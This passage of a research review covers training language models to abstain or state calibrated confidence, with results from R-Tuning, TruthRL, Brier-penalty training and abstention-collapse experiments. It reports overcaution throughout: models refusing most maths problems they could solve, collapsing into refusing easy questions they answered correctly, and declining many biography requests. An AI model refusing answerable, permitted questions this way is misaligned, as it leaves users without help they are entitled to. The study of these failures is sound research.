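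Labelling a question as unknown after one wrong answer is crude. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples several answers to each question and gives more weight in training to facts the model knows better. *TruthRL* includes a version of R-Tuning that labels a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers are wrong. Even so, a Llama model trained this way on factual questions learned to refuse problems it could solve. It refused 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where it had previously got 83% right.

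Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the order of the two kinds of training matters. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests first and questions they couldn't answer second lost a substantial amount of correct knowledge, while models trained in the reverse order kept it.

### Setting a price on abstention

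Reinforcement learning lets developers choose how much an abstention is worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and "I don't know" earns $r$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 1$ on average, so answering is better when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried several values of $r$ on two small models, using medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

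| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstaining could not beat a blind guess among four options, and neither model abstained. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong and right answers each fell by 17 percentage points. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 71% to 82%, so it was not abstaining at random, but a user who values a right answer as much as they dislike a wrong one would have gained nothing. The test set had only about 100 questions, so most of these figures have a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

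In a variant of the experiment, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on data in which they had changed a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know", then applied the reinforcement learning. With an abstention reward of 0, this model declined 73% of the questions and was right on 48% of those it attempted, the same accuracy as before any training. Without the random labels, Granite declined a similar share but was right on 71% of its attempts. Each accuracy figure is based on fewer than 30 attempted questions, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if reinforcement learning teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer, while random labels teach it to decline regardless of what it knows.

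On mathematics problems without answer options, the reward had no effect on abstention. Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies before training, so there was almost nothing for the reward to reinforce. Its errors still fell from 54% to 34%, because it got better at mathematics. Fine-tuning it on random abstentions before applying the reward did get it to abstain, but its correct answers then fell to 35%.

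A single value of $r$ also sets the same level of caution for every user. *TIAR* (2026) describes a version in which the user states a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns $2t - 1$. Substituting this for $r$ in the formula gives $p > t$, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$.

### TruthRL

The best-controlled test of an abstention reward is *TruthRL*, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. It trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared them with models trained on the same questions in other ways. One comparison changed only the reward for abstaining, from 0 to −1, so that an abstention got the same score as an error. In the results below, the models had no supporting documents and had to answer from memory.

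| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, only a prompt | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstaining earns −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstaining earns 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
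| Qwen2.5 7B | None, only a prompt | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.3% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 63.6% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Abstaining earns −1 | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Abstaining earns 0 | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 74% |

The three-outcome reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.4 points and its error rate by 28 points. Qwen's accuracy fell by almost 6 points, or about a fifth of its right answers. In both models, accuracy on attempted questions rose by more than 20 points. R-Tuning did not change Qwen's accuracy on attempted questions and lowered Llama's. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, which suggests that its refusals were selective but that fine-tuning on unknown facts was itself harmful.

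The choice of grader affected the results far more than the size of the reward for abstaining. When Llama had documents to consult, raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increased its abstentions from 15% to 34% and lowered its accuracy from 58% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple matching rule, the trained model abstained on 96% of questions and got none right. The rule presumably marked many correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so the model learned to abstain instead.

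The effect carried over to questions from other collections. On Natural Questions, Llama's errors without documents fell from 49% to 31% while its accuracy stayed at 44%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, errors fell from 54% to 19% and accuracy fell by less than a point. On GSM8K, where R-Tuning had led to near-total refusal, the model trained with three outcomes still got 85% right. All of these questions are short and have one correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about essays or advice.

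For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, the average error rate across four question sets fell from 29% to 21%, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5 was wrong on 28% of the same questions, although it got many more right. The study includes no controlled comparison on the strongest commercial models.

### Keeping up with what the model knows

*TruthRL* labelled questions as known or unknown to the model before training, then tested rewarding abstention only on the unknown ones. This refinement slightly lowered the overall score, probably because the model's knowledge changes during training while the labels stay fixed.

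*REIN* (2026) updates its estimate of which questions the model knows as training proceeds. The current model attempts each question several times, and if any attempt is right, abstaining on that question counts as unnecessary and reduces the reward. This standard is demanding because one lucky guess makes a question count as known. *REIN* also trains the model to report its own errors. The model reasons towards a draft answer, writes a reflection on whether the reasoning is reliable, and then gives a final answer. A separate reward depends on whether the model assessed the draft correctly in its reflection, so it can be rewarded for recognising its own mistake.

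For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for refusing each question according to how often the model answered it correctly before this training. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the model earns 0.2 for refusing a question it got right 80% of the time and 0.7 for refusing one it got right 30% of the time. The method also lowers this reward when the model starts to refuse too much.

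### Penalties that silence a model

That precaution addresses a known danger. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* explains why a model can learn to refuse questions that it answers almost perfectly. Suppose the model answers with probability $P$, which depends on a raw score $v$ through $P = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If answering earns $m$ points more than abstaining on average, the expected reward changes with $v$ at the rate

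$$P(1-P)\,m.$$

When $P$ is 0.5, the factor in front of $m$ is 0.25. When $P$ has fallen to 0.001, the factor is about 0.001, so training gives the model almost no push to answer even a question worth answering. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which ought to pull $P$ back up, but this pull contains the same factor and so weakens as well.

Training a model on hard questions can make it reluctant to answer easy ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average, then tested it on 500 easy questions. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, although it was still right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer. The probability stayed at 100% in a control run that removed the reward signal only from the hard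 questions, which shows that the reluctance came from training on those questions. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and, in a single run, began to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps.

The results from Jha and colleagues fit this account. When Granite had to answer every question, it was right 47% of the time, which would earn an average of −0.06. Abstaining earned more than that when its reward was 0 or 0.3, and at both values Granite mostly or completely stopped answering. Qwen would have earned 0.35 by answering everything, slightly more than the highest abstention reward, and it never collapsed into abstaining.

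GRPO, which compares several replies to the same question, can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for errors, because many versions divide each reply's advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight replies are abstentions worth 0 and the eighth is an error, the error's advantage is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would get about +2.6. Once answers become rare, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A developer who chose a penalty of 9 to get a threshold of 90% would then train the model to answer even questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

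TruthRL avoided this problem partly because its penalty was already 1. Its training questions may also have been easy enough that answering scored higher on average than abstaining, especially when the model was given documents. The researchers who ran the collapse experiments chose question mixtures that would produce collapse, so the results show that it can happen but not how often.

### Why a Brier penalty rewards truthful confidence

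A model can also learn to attach an honest confidence to every answer and let the user decide whether to rely on it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which for a single answer is the squared difference between $q$ and that 1 or 0.

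If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The expected reward is $p$ minus this penalty, which simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true probability as its confidence. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

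Suppose the model's best guess at a birthday has a 30% chance of being right. The table compares three reports.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under a right-wrong reward, all three reports would earn 0.3, so training would put no pressure on the stated confidence.

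Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the truthful 30% guess would average −0.21, and the model could score higher by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with 0% confidence, which incurs no penalty. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining creates the same problem, even with the reward for correctness. The average penalty for a truthful report on the 30% guess is then 0.61, more than the 0.30 that correctness adds on average, so a deliberate error scores higher. Combined with the reward for correctness, the Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

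Even with both parts of the reward, the incentive to improve on very hard questions is weak, because $p^2$ is almost flat near zero. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* recommends giving correctness more weight than the penalty. With a weight of 2, the truthful reward becomes $p + p^2$, which rises steadily from $p = 0$.

### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that came with paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including SimpleQA and school mathematics.

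| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-wrong reward and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it elsewhere. The model's stated confidence had been useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but became moderately informative. Its AUROC of 0.68 is still slightly below the 0.71 in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, so abstaining on low-confidence answers would still withhold many correct ones. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.21).

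Damani and colleagues had also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, so they tested whether this instruction explained the gain. Giving it to the model trained on right-wrong rewards lowered that model's HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Dropping the analysis from the model trained with the penalty raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

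On HotpotQA, the answer-token probabilities of the model trained with only a right-wrong reward had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of the stated confidence of the model trained with the calibration penalty. On these familiar questions, the penalty seems to have taught the model to report something it could already compute. On the six other datasets, whose questions were new to the model, the token probabilities reached only 0.60, and the stated confidence predicted correctness better.

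One version of the model was briefly fine-tuned on written examples of uncertainty analysis before the reinforcement learning. After training on mathematics, this version had the best calibration on other subjects, but its accuracy on them was 44%, compared with 48% for the untrained model and 51% for the version trained without the examples.

Rewards need to depend on whether answers are correct to improve calibration reliably. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for answers to which the models themselves gave high token probabilities, without checking whether the answers were correct. Gemma 2 2B's expected calibration error fell from 0.16 to 0.05 on one set of multiple-choice science questions but didn't improve on school mathematics, and another version of the method made calibration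 worse on both.

### Long answers

A biography contains many claims, so it can't be reduced to one answer with one confidence level. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave long answers a reward of 1 only if a grading model found every claim supported, with smaller deductions for answers that contained little information. They trained on short questions at the same time, with a small reward for refusing to answer. The table shows the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were supported.

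| Model and test | Supported claims per answer, before → after | Unsupported claims per answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, general topics | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, general topics | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

For Qwen's biographies, where most claims had been false, the training was a clear success. On general topics, where about nine in ten claims had been true, it removed roughly three true claims for every false one. An all-or-nothing reward encourages such cuts, because omitting even a claim that is probably true raises the chance that the answer has no errors. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors 36% of the time, and an answer with ten claims 60% of the time.

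The models' caution also extended from short questions to long ones. Human reviewers found that the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the biography requests, and MiMo about 20%. The reward did not encourage either model to keep a doubtful claim and mark it as doubtful, as a careful human biographer often would.

### Knowledge of its own limits or a style of refusing

Higher accuracy on attempted questions rules out random refusal, but it doesn't prove that a model's refusals depend on its own knowledge. The model might have learned to refuse questions about obscure people, which are usually hard for almost any model of its size. Success on new question sets doesn't settle this either, because the model could recognize obscure names there too.

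A better test would be to train a model on refusals that match a different model's gaps in knowledge. If the trained model relies on its own knowledge, it should do worse with these borrowed labels than with labels that match its own gaps. Jha and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test by training a model on random labels, and it refused indiscriminately. Becker and colleagues came closer, because their models learned to refuse often only when the other training answers were within the models' knowledge.

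When Wang and colleagues trained MiMo, its errors on trivia questions fell sharply in the first 40 steps, while its accuracy hardly changed and began to rise only afterwards. A few dozen updates are probably not enough to teach a model from scratch to recognize what it knows, so the training more likely taught MiMo to refuse based on a signal it already had. Some of the early drop in errors could still come from indiscriminate refusal.

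### Causes and remedies

Most of these experiments try to reduce confident errors, and they can succeed without showing what causes those errors. R-Tuning, for example, changes which questions the model sees answered, adds refusals and teaches a new format, all in one step. A drop in errors could therefore fit any of the five explanations.

The comparison within TruthRL does isolate a cause, because the two Llama models had the same starting point, questions and training method, and differed only in the reward for abstaining. One ended up with 57% wrong answers and the other with 16%. This confirms the prediction that scoring can determine whether a model guesses. It doesn't explain why Llama was wrong on 45% of the questions before this training, or why OpenAI's o4-mini guesses so much more than GPT-5-mini.

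Damani and colleagues isolate the effect of a reward on stated confidence in the same way. On unfamiliar questions, right-wrong rewards raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, and adding the Brier penalty lowered it to 0.21. But the base model was already poorly calibrated and had no prior training on human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that training can improve calibration, but it doesn't test whether preference training usually damages it.

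The pretraining explanation predicts that learning to abstain won't teach a model facts it lacks. This held in TruthRL, where neither model got more questions right after learning to abstain when answering without documents. Any explanation that separates knowledge from willingness to answer makes the same prediction, so this result doesn't favour the pretraining explanation over the others.

If models had no internal signal of what they know, abstention rewards could only have taught them to refuse at random or refuse every question. Instead, Llama's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 47% to 70%, which is strong evidence against that version of the knowledge-boundary explanation, at least for short factual questions. The rise fits the version in which the signal exists but doesn't control the answer. It can't show whether the signal was already this strong before training, because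 the rewards may have strengthened it.

Exposure bias gets the least support from these experiments, because training a model on its own answers reduced falsehoods substantially only when the reward made abstaining better than being wrong. Llama trained with TruthRL, which uses the model's own current answers, was wrong on 19% of CRAG questions when given documents, compared with 44% after training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. But the model that trained on its own answers and lost a point for abstaining was still wrong on 40% of the questions.
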